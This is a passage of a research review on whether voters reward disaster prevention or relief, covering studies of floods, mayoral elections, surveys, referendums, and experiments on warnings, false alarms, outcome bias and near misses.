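This estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved together if there had been no flood. They did between 1994 and 1998, when the party gained about 4.6 points in both. Nearly all the flooded districts were in the former East Germany, where Schröder's opposition to a war in Iraq might have won extra support. But monthly polls showed his party almost equally popular in the flooded regions and the rest of the country until July. It became more popular in the flooded regions than elsewhere only after the water rose.

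About 2 points of the gain remained at the 2005 election. By 2009 the estimate had fallen to about 1 point, and Bechtel and Hainmueller could no longer distinguish it from zero when they controlled for local conditions. They regard the Elbe flood as close to a best case for voter gratitude, because the help was enormous, easy to credit to the government and recent on election day. If even that gratitude mostly faded within seven years, a government can expect little for a levee that first holds back a flood twenty years after it was built.

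The Elbe study counted a district as affected if it had a flood warning or if soldiers had to strengthen its levees, even if the water never got in, so it does not compare relief with prevention. Some voters may have been rewarding prevention they saw soldiers carry out. Bechtel and Hainmueller found larger rewards in the districts that suffered most, but they could not separate the effect of the sandbagging from that of the relief money.

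Relief does not always win so many votes. Neugart and Rode (2018), who used flood maps from the German Aerospace Center to study smaller areas, found that relief gained the governing party 0.9 to 2.5 points more in flooded East German municipalities than in flooded West German ones. After Katrina, the US government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters had already formed their opinion of the administration from news coverage of the slow rescue before the money arrived.

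#### Disasters just before an election

*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025), a study of 10,918 candidate results in American mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021, suggests that timing matters a great deal. When a disaster struck in the three months before the vote, the sitting mayor's vote share rose by about 6 points. Disasters earlier in the year before the election had no clear effect.

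Taheri Hosseinkhani concludes that voters are short-sighted, and argues that successful preparation goes unrewarded because it produces no dramatic event. But the data contain no measure of prevention, so the study cannot show whether voters reward it. The measure of disasters is also crude, because it counts a disaster anywhere in a state as affecting every city there. A hurricane in Houston would count for the mayor of El Paso, more than 600 miles away.

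Changes in who votes may explain part of the mayors' gain. Disasters in the year before an election reduced turnout by 1.4 percentage points on average. If the people who did not vote were those who had lost their houses and were angriest with the mayor, the mayor's share of the vote would rise without anyone changing their mind. Taheri Hosseinkhani raises this possibility but lacks the individual voter data to test it.

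### French mayors and prevention plans

In France, disasters hurt mayors' chances of re-election. Morvan and Paty, in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), studied municipalities whose mayors ran again between 2008 and 2020. Mayors who expect to lose may not run, so studying only those who ran could understate the electoral harm. To correct for this, Morvan and Paty used a Heckman model, which estimates who runs as well as who wins.

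Natural disasters significantly reduced a mayor's chance of re-election. Prevention plans limited the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but voters rewarded mayors only for investment spending and reducing debt, not for having a plan. This study comes closer than the German or American mayoral studies to testing prevention itself, and its results match Healy and Malhotra's in a country with different institutions.

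French voters can have reasons other than short-sightedness for not thanking the mayor for a risk prevention plan. The prefect, who represents the national government, is responsible for drawing up these plans, and they often restrict building on dangerous land. A landowner who can no longer build may see the plan as a loss, even if the neighbors feel protected by it.

A plan might also help a mayor indirectly. If it keeps a flood from draining the town's budget, the mayor can invest more and borrow less. Voters reward both, though they may not connect either with the plan. Morvan and Paty did not measure this effect.

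### Protection that people experience directly

Airline passengers see prevention at work every time they go through airport security. Healy and Malhotra suggest that it is an exception to their findings, and that politicians may even spend too much on it because voters notice it, but they have no data on how many votes it wins. If voters reward airport security because they experience it directly, they should also reward natural-disaster prevention that reaches them at home or in their neighborhoods.

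Evidence from an American program in the late 1990s suggests that voters may reward prevention. Under Project Impact, FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and residents. From 1996 to 2000, the Democratic vote shifted 1.9 points more in the party's favor in participating counties than in others. But FEMA chose the communities, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the vote. Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive. The new Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

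Better evidence comes from Mexico City, where many households have an unreliable water supply. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) studied a program to help households get through periods of water scarcity. Only poorer areas qualified, so they used difference-in-differences to compare neighborhoods that received the program with similar ones that did not. The party that ran the program gained more support in the neighborhoods that received it, in elections for both president and governor. They suggest this happened because people relied less on inadequate water sources.

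This is a clear case of voters rewarding protection against future harm, but it does not show which feature of the protection they were rewarding. The benefit had three advantages that a levee lacks: it went to individual households, as relief payments do; people could notice it in an ordinary dry season; and it arrived before the next election, so even short-sighted voters had a reason to be grateful.

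An earlier study of the same city weakens the idea that only private payments win votes. After an earthquake in September 2017, the city government offered credits for rebuilding homes. It also ran a program to reduce future risk through building inspections, training and help for neighbors to organize. Martinez-Alvarez and Rodriguez-Valadez (2023), in *Natural Hazards, Social Policy, and Electoral Performance*, compared where the help went with how the vote changed in the 2018 election. The governing party lost the city badly, but voters responded as much to the risk-reduction program as to the credits.

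The inspections and training were mostly shared benefits, but residents took part in them and met the people providing them. The programs also came within months of an earthquake, when people already believed the danger was real. Martinez-Alvarez and Rodriguez-Valadez found only small effects and do not claim that the programs caused the change in the vote.

Voters do not always reward a policy that benefits individual households. As wildfires worsened in California, insurers began refusing to renew policies on homes in dangerous areas. From 2019, the state barred them from doing this for one year in ZIP codes affected by wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* compares voting in areas with and without these moratoria and finds no overall effect on support for incumbents.

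Keeping one's insurance is a private benefit worth a great deal of money, but it is easy to overlook. A homeowner whose insurer would otherwise have dropped them gets the usual renewal notice and may never learn that the state was involved. In Mexico City, by contrast, a family could see that it had more water than the year before.

Incumbents gained modestly where insurers had dropped few homeowners before the moratorium, but not where people had been losing their insurance for years. Stoll-Dansereau found in *Moratorium Shield* that the policy prevented far more nonrenewals in riskier ZIP codes, which were probably also the places where people had been losing insurance the longest. If so, incumbents got the least credit from the people the moratorium helped most.

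*Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* attributes this to whether voters thought the policy was sufficient. One more year of insurance may look like a solution to people who have just begun to worry about losing it, but those whose neighbors have been losing theirs for years may expect to lose it the following year anyway. Surveys from before the moratorium suggest another reason, which is that people in the worst-hit areas already had a lower opinion of the governor and were less likely to change it.

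## Surveys: what people say about prevention and relief

Most Americans say the government should put preventing disasters ahead of paying for relief, although voters seem to have rewarded only relief in presidential elections. Gilens and colleagues, whose study appeared in the Journal of Politics in April 2026, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% ranked prevention first and 20% relief.

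A survey company recruited these people to fill quotas for characteristics such as age, race and party, rather than choosing them at random. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population more closely, but weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, people who volunteer for surveys may take more interest in public affairs than other people do.

### Ranking prevention and relief

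Gilens and colleagues told participants that prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster" and that relief is when it spends later to respond to one. These definitions assume that prevention works, so the choice is almost one between a flood and no flood, while voters considering an actual levee also have to judge whether it will hold.

People also wanted more spending on relief. The researchers asked about each kind of spending separately and reminded people that much more of it might mean higher taxes. On a scale from 0 ("much less") to 1 ("much more"), answers averaged 0.72 for prevention and 0.68 for relief. The large gap appeared only when people had to rank the two, and strong majorities of Republicans and of Trump voters ranked prevention first.

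The pandemic may have raised the 2021 figures somewhat. By the fall of 2023, the share of people who wanted more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for relief. The share who ranked prevention first had fallen by about 5 points, which still left a clear majority. Some people also thought of prevention without being prompted. Before mentioning prevention or relief, the researchers asked participants to write down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention, while 33% brought up relief.

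### Dividing a fixed budget

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, got a much more even split when they asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave $48 million to preparedness. This is compatible with the 69% figure, because someone can think prevention matters more and still set aside half the money for disasters that happen anyway. People who are unsure may also split the money evenly.

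Bechtel and Mannino interpret the result as public reluctance to invest in preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues interpret it as mass support. Actual budgets favor the second interpretation. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010. At that ratio, preparedness would get about $3 million of the $100 million, and the median person wanted to give it roughly fifteen times that amount.

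Living through a disaster made no clear difference to how people divided the money. Bechtel and Mannino asked their 2,618 participants how natural disasters had affected their households in the past ten years. Those who had suffered most gave preparedness about $0.6 million more than those who had suffered least, well within the margin of error of about $2 million. County records of damage and injuries did not predict the answers either. Patience did, but only slightly. The most patient people gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient. If short-sightedness were the main obstacle to prevention, the gap would probably be bigger.

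Information made more difference. Participants who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness an average of $49.7 million, compared with $44.4 million among those who had not read this. Some reluctance therefore comes from not knowing how well preparation can work. But even the participants who had read this gave about half the money to relief. They may have doubted the claim, or felt that the government owes victims help whatever the return.

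In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked people how they would vote on a local dam that would reduce damage by $20 million per flood. The river flooded about once every ten years, so the dam would save an average of $2 million a year. Support averaged 6.3 on a ten-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. Supporting the dam was reasonable at either price, since even the expensive one would pay for itself in about seven years. But a sevenfold difference in cost changed average support by only half a point, which suggests that many people approved of the idea of flood protection without weighing its cost.

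### Would people re-elect a governor who spent on prevention?

To find out whether people would vote for prevention as well as approve of it, Gilens and colleagues asked each participant to rate four versions of a governor seeking re-election, from 0 (definitely would not vote for this governor) to 1 (definitely would). Two versions differed in whether the governor had spent more on prevention, and the other two in whether the governor had spent more on relief. Participants read that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it, and that the others had avoided tax increases and cuts by not spending more.

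| | Governor spent more | Governor did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.569 | 0.439 | 0.130 |
| Relief | 0.483 | 0.446 | 0.037 |

The researchers estimated the two rewards with this equation:

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₂x₃ + ε

Here y is a person's rating of a governor. The variable x₁ is 1 for people told to imagine that they had voted for the governor last time, and 0 for everyone else. The variable x₂ is 1 for governors described by their record on prevention, and x₃ is 1 for governors who spent more. The reward for spending more is then b₃ for relief and b₃ + b₄ for prevention. The reward for prevention was 3.3 times the reward for relief.

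That ratio is large partly because relief gained the governor so little support. The change in the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor is easier to interpret. That share rose by 9.9 percentage points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 points with more spending on relief.

The result held when the researchers looked only at the first of the four governors each person rated, when there were no others yet to compare. A more serious concern is that participants, unlike most voters going to the polls, had just judged ten arguments for putting relief first and nine for putting prevention first, including an estimate that each dollar of prevention saves $15.

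*Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment at Stony Brook University, described only one policy to each participant, so that no one compared the two side by side. People read about a fictional community facing a flood, and they supported prevention as much as relief. They favored prevention only when the residents were uncooperative, because support for relief then fell. In Kim's poster *Prevention or Relief?*, which appears to describe an early version of the experiment, the governor proposed an $80 million tax, costing the average taxpayer about $100, either to build a drainage canal or to restore the town after the flood. The uncooperative residents vowed to defy evacuation orders.

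The Stony Brook result is evidence against the idea that Americans prefer relief, but it doesn't show the large advantage for prevention that Gilens and colleagues found. The two policies were about equally popular when the victims seemed willing to help themselves.

### Effort and success in Malawi

Hypothetical candidates in Malawi gained more support from relief work than from preparedness work. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) interviewed 810 people in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Each person chose six times between two candidates for parliament after an imaginary flood. The descriptions covered whether each candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan, whether the plan had limited the damage, whether the candidate had attended meetings to coordinate relief, and whether they had given money to the village.

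Participants knew what the candidates had done, so a lack of information cannot explain why they preferred work on relief. But a plan that had limited the damage won about as much support as a donation to the village. Hartmann concludes that people value preparedness when it works but expect it to fail. Participants who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had paid off also gave more credit for such work, though Hartmann calls this evidence only suggestive.

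Low expectations may not be the whole explanation, because participants already knew from the descriptions whether each plan had worked. They may also have liked candidates who showed concern for victims. Visiting the disaster site won more votes than anything else a candidate did, and participants may have seen going to relief meetings as a similar sign of concern. Suspicion of corruption, which drives Gailmard and Patty's model, probably does not explain the result, because work on preparedness earned about the same credit whether or not the candidate had a record of corruption.

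The Malawi experiment suggests a limitation of the American surveys. When a survey question stipulates that prevention works, respondents have no reason to discount it for possible failure. A governor who has spent money on a levee that no flood has yet tested can claim credit only for trying to prevent damage.

### Votes on prevention itself

State referendums show how people vote on prevention when it has a price. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine, or 82%. From 1990 to 2016, voters approved 75% of the 1,895 referendums on all subjects that legislatures put to them at general elections.

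Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, since one more defeat would have lowered its approval rate to 73%. Two of the nine successes, in Missouri and Louisiana, were also more about emergency reserve funds than preventing damage. Without them, the rate is seven out of nine, or 78%. Voters seem to approve spending on prevention about as often as they approve other measures that legislatures put to them.

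The researchers found only one referendum with a statewide poll to compare with the result. About two weeks before Californians voted on Proposition 1E, the 2006 flood-control bond, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion said they would support it. It won 64.3% of the vote, so in this case people voted as they had told pollsters they would.

Georgia Tech's article about the study, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, goes too far in presenting the referendums as evidence that people vote for candidates who favor prevention, because referendums don't have candidates.

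### Why surveys and election returns disagree

Surveys and election results conflict less over relief than they seem to. In Healy and Malhotra's election data, only relief paid directly to individuals clearly won votes. People answering a survey question about a governor's relief budget think mainly as taxpayers, and none of them receives a relief check. Relief could therefore win little support in surveys and still win a good deal in elections, where some voters have had their losses covered. This does not explain why prevention does so well in surveys and so badly in elections.

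#### Voters may not hear about prevention

Gilens and colleagues prefer the explanation that voters rarely hear about prevention spending. This fits their governor experiment, in which people who learned of the spending rewarded it, and the evidence from Mexico City, where households could see the water program working.

But besides informing people, a survey question briefly gets their full attention and leaves out the governor's party, the economy and everything else in a campaign. In an election, a voter may read a leaflet about new floodgates and soon forget it. If hypothetical questions work because people are paying attention, publicity will win fewer votes than the surveys imply. The results from Malawi also suggest that some voters will want to know that the floodgates worked.

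#### Stated support may be cheap

A reader of *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a blog post about the study, objected that people say they want to help the climate but will not accept higher gas prices or lost jobs.

Some of the survey answers support this suspicion. After reading the arguments, participants in Gilens and colleagues' survey rated their agreement with putting prevention ahead of relief and with putting relief ahead of prevention. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.76 for the first and 0.58 for the second. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.33. Many people evidently agreed with part of whatever they had just read. The small effect of the dam's price also suggests this.

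But the main explanation cannot be that people endorse prevention in surveys because doing so commits them to nothing. If it were, voters would reject prevention when they had to pay for it, and in most of the referendums they approved it. Prevention also kept its lead when people read the arguments on both sides, so the tendency to agree does not explain that lead.

#### Politicians may misread voters

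Legislators seem to underestimate how much their constituents care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. As Gilens and colleagues describe the study, participants learned what their state spent and what disasters had cost it, and on average wanted about six times as much spending on each. Legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the research.

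This mistake could explain why governments spend so little on prevention, but not why voters fail to reward the spending they do see through. To explain both, it would also have to keep politicians from publicizing their work. A mayor who thinks nobody cares about storm drains will not hold a press conference about them, so residents never hear about the work and the mayor never learns that they care.

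Legislators may also be less mistaken than they appear. Anderson and colleagues found that legislators responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. A legislator who knows that people like preparedness, but thinks it won't change how they vote, would behave the same way. Election returns suggest that this legislator would often be right about how people vote.

#### People may like prevention but vote on other things

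A voter can want better levees without caring enough about them to abandon a party or forgive a tax increase. This would explain why prevention wins referendums, where voters decide on it alone, but wins few votes for presidents, whom voters judge on many issues.

Voters may also not see prevention as the government's job. Wehde and Nowlin, in *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, surveyed residents of coastal counties from the South Atlantic to the Gulf of Mexico and found that they gave governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. People who hold themselves or their neighbors responsible have less reason to credit or blame a governor for how well their town is prepared.

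Some evidence points the other way. Gilens and colleagues cite a survey in a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most respondents thought government policies had affected how prepared their neighborhood was, for better or worse, and these opinions were related to whether they opposed the mayor. But people who already disliked the mayor may have blamed the city government for the flood, and the recent flood had also drawn attention to the subject.

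Of these explanations, low awareness and low priority fit the evidence best, and they probably work together. Nicholas Short, a co-author of the study, told Georgia Tech that voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the suffering it would avoid. The surveys support this claim better than the much stronger claim that prevention wins elections.

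### A field test that could decide

A better test would use a real governor who had paid for flood protection across a state, since another survey about a hypothetical governor can't settle the matter. Before the next election, researchers could choose precincts at random and send every household in them a letter about the flood protection. Households in other precincts would get a letter about relief that had cost the same amount, or a plain reminder of the election date. Because precincts report vote totals, the researchers could measure the letters' effect on the vote without asking anyone how they voted.

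Ideally, the state would hold a referendum on more flood protection the same day. The two results together would help separate explanations that one result alone could not distinguish.

| Explanation | Governor's vote where people got the prevention letter | Referendum on more prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Voters do not hear about prevention | Rises | Passes |
| Stated support is cheap | Hardly changes | Fails, despite good polls |
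| People like prevention but vote on other things | Hardly changes | Passes |

The test would have to be large. Suppose that the letter gained the governor 0.77 points, as much as the rise in relief from $1 to $10 a person in Healy and Malhotra's estimates, and that similar precincts typically differ by about 3 points for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 240 precincts in each group:

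2 × (2.8 × 3 ÷ 0.77)² ≈ 240

Some precincts could get a visit from a canvasser instead of a letter. If the governor gained votes only where canvassers had talked with people about flooding, the problem would be that voters lacked attention to the issue rather than information about it. Half of the letters could also include evidence that the work had succeeded, such as a photograph of high water against a new levee, to test whether American voters care about proof as much as voters in Malawi did.

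Testing whether politicians misread voters takes a separate experiment. Researchers could give randomly chosen legislators the results of a survey in their districts, then see whether they voted more money for prevention and told their constituents they had done so. If they did neither, they probably already knew what voters thought and did not expect those views to affect the next election.

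## Experiments on warnings, false alarms and near misses

Prevention often starts with a warning, and the person who gives it takes a personal risk. If the disaster never comes, people may decide the warner was foolish and ignore what they say next. Experimenters have good evidence that potential warners fear blame and that people judge decisions by their results. They disagree more about whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

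### Fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm from the virus, which would otherwise kill millions. The money would be wasted if the virus never emerged.

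The vaccine is a bargain. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it amounts to 100,000 deaths on average, so the vaccine costs $100,000 for each life it can be expected to save. But 19 times out of 20, the warner would have called for a $10 billion vaccine against a virus that never appeared.

The researchers told half the participants that a warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively. Even the named group leaned slightly toward warning, since the midpoint of the scale is 4.

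Anonymity had no drawback in this study, because the researchers assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. Officials might pay less attention to a real anonymous warning, since they could not check who wrote it. Caviola and colleagues propose a system that would publish an expert's evidence and field but withhold their name.

People who stay silent can also get blamed, if the disaster happens. Let p be the probability of disaster, B the blame for a false alarm and S the blame for having said nothing before a disaster. An expert who cared only about avoiding blame would warn when

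p × S > (1 − p) × B

At a probability of 5%, this expert speaks up only if the blame for silence is more than 19 times the blame for a false alarm. At 1%, it has to be more than 99 times.

The researchers tested whether people are more afraid to warn of a disaster when it is unlikely. They asked 539 Americans to imagine a coming storm. In one version, the storm was only 1% likely to turn deadly but would then kill 100 million people. In the other, it was 99% likely to and would kill one million, so the expected deaths were nearly equal (1,000,000 and 990,000). To warn anonymously, participants would have to give up a quarter of a month's income. On average, they were more willing to pay this when the storm was unlikely (3.67, compared with 3.24 for the likely storm), and they also feared blame more (4.39, compared with 3.65). The 381 participants in a Chinese version were more willing than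 the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

The unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, which makes the result harder to interpret. Participants may have feared either being wrong or sounding hysterical about 100 million deaths.

The researchers found a similar pattern among people whose jobs can involve giving such warnings. They asked 498 elected local policymakers in the US to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The policymakers were less willing to sign the article when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The average scores on a five-point scale, where higher presumably means more willing to sign, were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. Policymakers therefore seem to have leaned toward signing in both cases.

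Another study asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about warning of risks from advanced AI. They worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk (an average of 3.56) than of a likely but moderate one (2.96), although the two were equally important to prepare for. The post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that some people who see real dangers in AI probably already keep quiet for fear of criticism.

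Weather forecasters warn much more freely. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites figures showing that about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters accept this because people generally consider a missed storm worse than a false alarm. By the formula above, a 75% false-alarm rate makes sense only for someone who treats a missed tornado as at least three times as bad as a false alarm. Warning people is also a forecaster's job, while the imaginary virus expert had to volunteer. Caviola and colleagues suggest making other warnings more like forecasts by regularly asking experts to list every risk they see, including the unlikely ones. An expert whose warning proved wrong could then say they were only answering a question.

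Participants were also much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. Suppose the most worried of five experts would warn alone, the second would warn after one other had, and so on up to the fifth, who would wait for the other four. All five would then warn, but if the most worried expert stayed silent, the rest would too. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed that differences in how likely experts think a risk is can start a chain of warnings like this.

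### Whether people really blame the warner

People who give warnings have reason to worry, because people often judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what was known at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it with medical cases like this one. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead.

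Surgery gives the man a longer life expectancy. If the age of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without surgery. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the doctor's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the thinking behind it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the man had died.

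Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70. Students rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one in 44% of the comparisons, the same in 46% and lower in 9%. Some remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which would have made the gap smaller. There were few students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

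In other experiments, Baron and Hershey found that outcomes affected people's judgment even when they thought outcomes should not. A bad outcome may remind people of the arguments against the decision. For example, a death in surgery may draw attention to the operation's 8% risk of death, and an unused vaccine to its price.

Another of their results is even closer to the problem of prevention. People judging choices between gambles thought better of a decision if they learned that the rejected option would have gone badly. Taxpayers lack the equivalent information about a vaccine because they never see the epidemic it prevented.

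Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge does not know everything the decision-maker knew. A false alarm is evidence about the expert who raised it, but its strength depends on the probability the expert gave. Suppose half of all experts who warn about viruses are careful and the other half warn about viruses that will not emerge. If an expert gives a virus a 5% chance of emerging and it does not emerge, the probability that the expert is careful should fall only from 50% to about 49%. If the expert had given it a 90% chance, that probability should fall to about 9%.

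People who hear a warning without a probability may assume that the expert was nearly certain. Caviola and colleagues found that when a predicted disaster did not occur, people blamed the warners less and considered them more trustworthy if they had said how likely it was. Some of the blame therefore probably comes from people overestimating how certain the warner was, which giving a probability can prevent.

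Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. In another of the ten studies, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the disaster did not happen. This matters because courts sometimes have to decide whether an official acted reasonably.

### What people do after a false alarm

People can blame a forecaster for an unnecessary evacuation and still leave when the next hurricane comes. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in September 2008, 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, despite warnings of "certain death". Past false alarms are one possible reason, as are the cost of leaving and doubts that the order took their own situation into account.

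To isolate the effect of false alarms, LeClerc had students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights (*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 2014). Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students whether to salt, and LeClerc set it to recommend salting at different probabilities of freezing for different groups.

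| Lowest chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Total cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Even the best advice, in the 20% row, was a false alarm nearly two times out of three, and students found this hard to accept. In an earlier version of the task, where following the aid was also the best policy, students stuck with its advice for only three nights on average.

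Students trusted the aid somewhat more when it gave fewer false alarms. Trust averaged 2.33 out of 6 when the aid advised salting at a 10% threshold and 2.76 at a 40% threshold. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice or how well they decided. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction changed little. The false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a much larger change might have had a stronger effect.

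Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% setting, students who saw the probability along with the advice followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

But probabilities can discourage people from acting. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting roads was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, but students who saw that chance salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. An expert who says "5%" may therefore escape blame for a false alarm but also persuade fewer people to prepare. Adding a recommendation may help. In another experiment with a similar choice between paying for protection and risking a loss, forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both.

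#### Tornado and hurricane warnings

Outside the laboratory, the evidence conflicts. The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms. Where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter could not assign false alarms at random, so places with many of them may also have been more dangerous for reasons missing from the data.

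Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found little evidence that false alarms make the public complacent. Another survey found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether residents responded to warnings, but not what they believed the rate to be. This is puzzling, because if people ignored warnings because they remembered too many false ones, their beliefs should have roughly matched the actual rate. Residents may copy neighbors or local officials who have become relaxed about warnings, or the counties may differ in some other way. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado strikes ten miles from a town, a resident might call the warning a false alarm, while a forecaster would not.

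Hurricane studies mostly suggest that people forgive false alarms. In July 1996, many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. Dillon's *Close encounters* recounts Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's finding that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. LeClerc cites an earlier review of hurricane evacuations, which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. People can watch a hurricane's path for days and see that the forecasters had good reason to worry, but tornado warnings come only minutes ahead, and residents may never see the storm that prompted them.

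Forecasters who want fewer false alarms usually have to accept more missed storms. In the years after a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the false-alarm rate fell from 73% to 70%, as The Christian Science Monitor reports, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. The change in the false-alarm rate looks tiny, but it understates how many fewer warnings people got. If each tornado gets at most one warning, these figures imply the following for every 100 tornadoes:

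| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 75 | 58 |
| False alarms | 203 | 135 |
| Tornadoes without a warning | 25 | 42 |

Residents got about a third fewer false alarms, but 17 more tornadoes in every 100 struck without a warning. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. Whether this tradeoff saved lives depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, and the surveys and casualty figures conflict on that point.

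### When a near miss is reassuring

A false alarm may come from a danger that was never close, but in a near miss the danger was real and luck prevented the disaster, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. People often find near misses reassuring. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes two experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. In the first, people who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less flood insurance than people who had not, and some bought none. In the second, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public.

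A lucky escape can be evidence about the risk if the odds are unknown. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Someone who doesn't know how many cards are red learns something from each draw, but would learn nothing if they knew it was an ordinary, reshuffled deck. People in the near-miss experiments had information that the risk was high, yet they acted as though their earlier luck had lowered it.

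Near misses can also make people more cautious if they see how close they came to disaster. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security expert Schneier (2015) quotes a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

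Suppose a river rises to six inches below the top of a levee. A mayor could tell residents that the levee held, or that another six inches would have flooded 2,000 homes. Dillon calls a near miss described the first way resilient, because it makes people feel protected, and one described the second way vulnerable. Dillon thinks near misses change how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people think it is. If so, describing the damage the river nearly did may counter the false reassurance better than repeating the probability of a flood.

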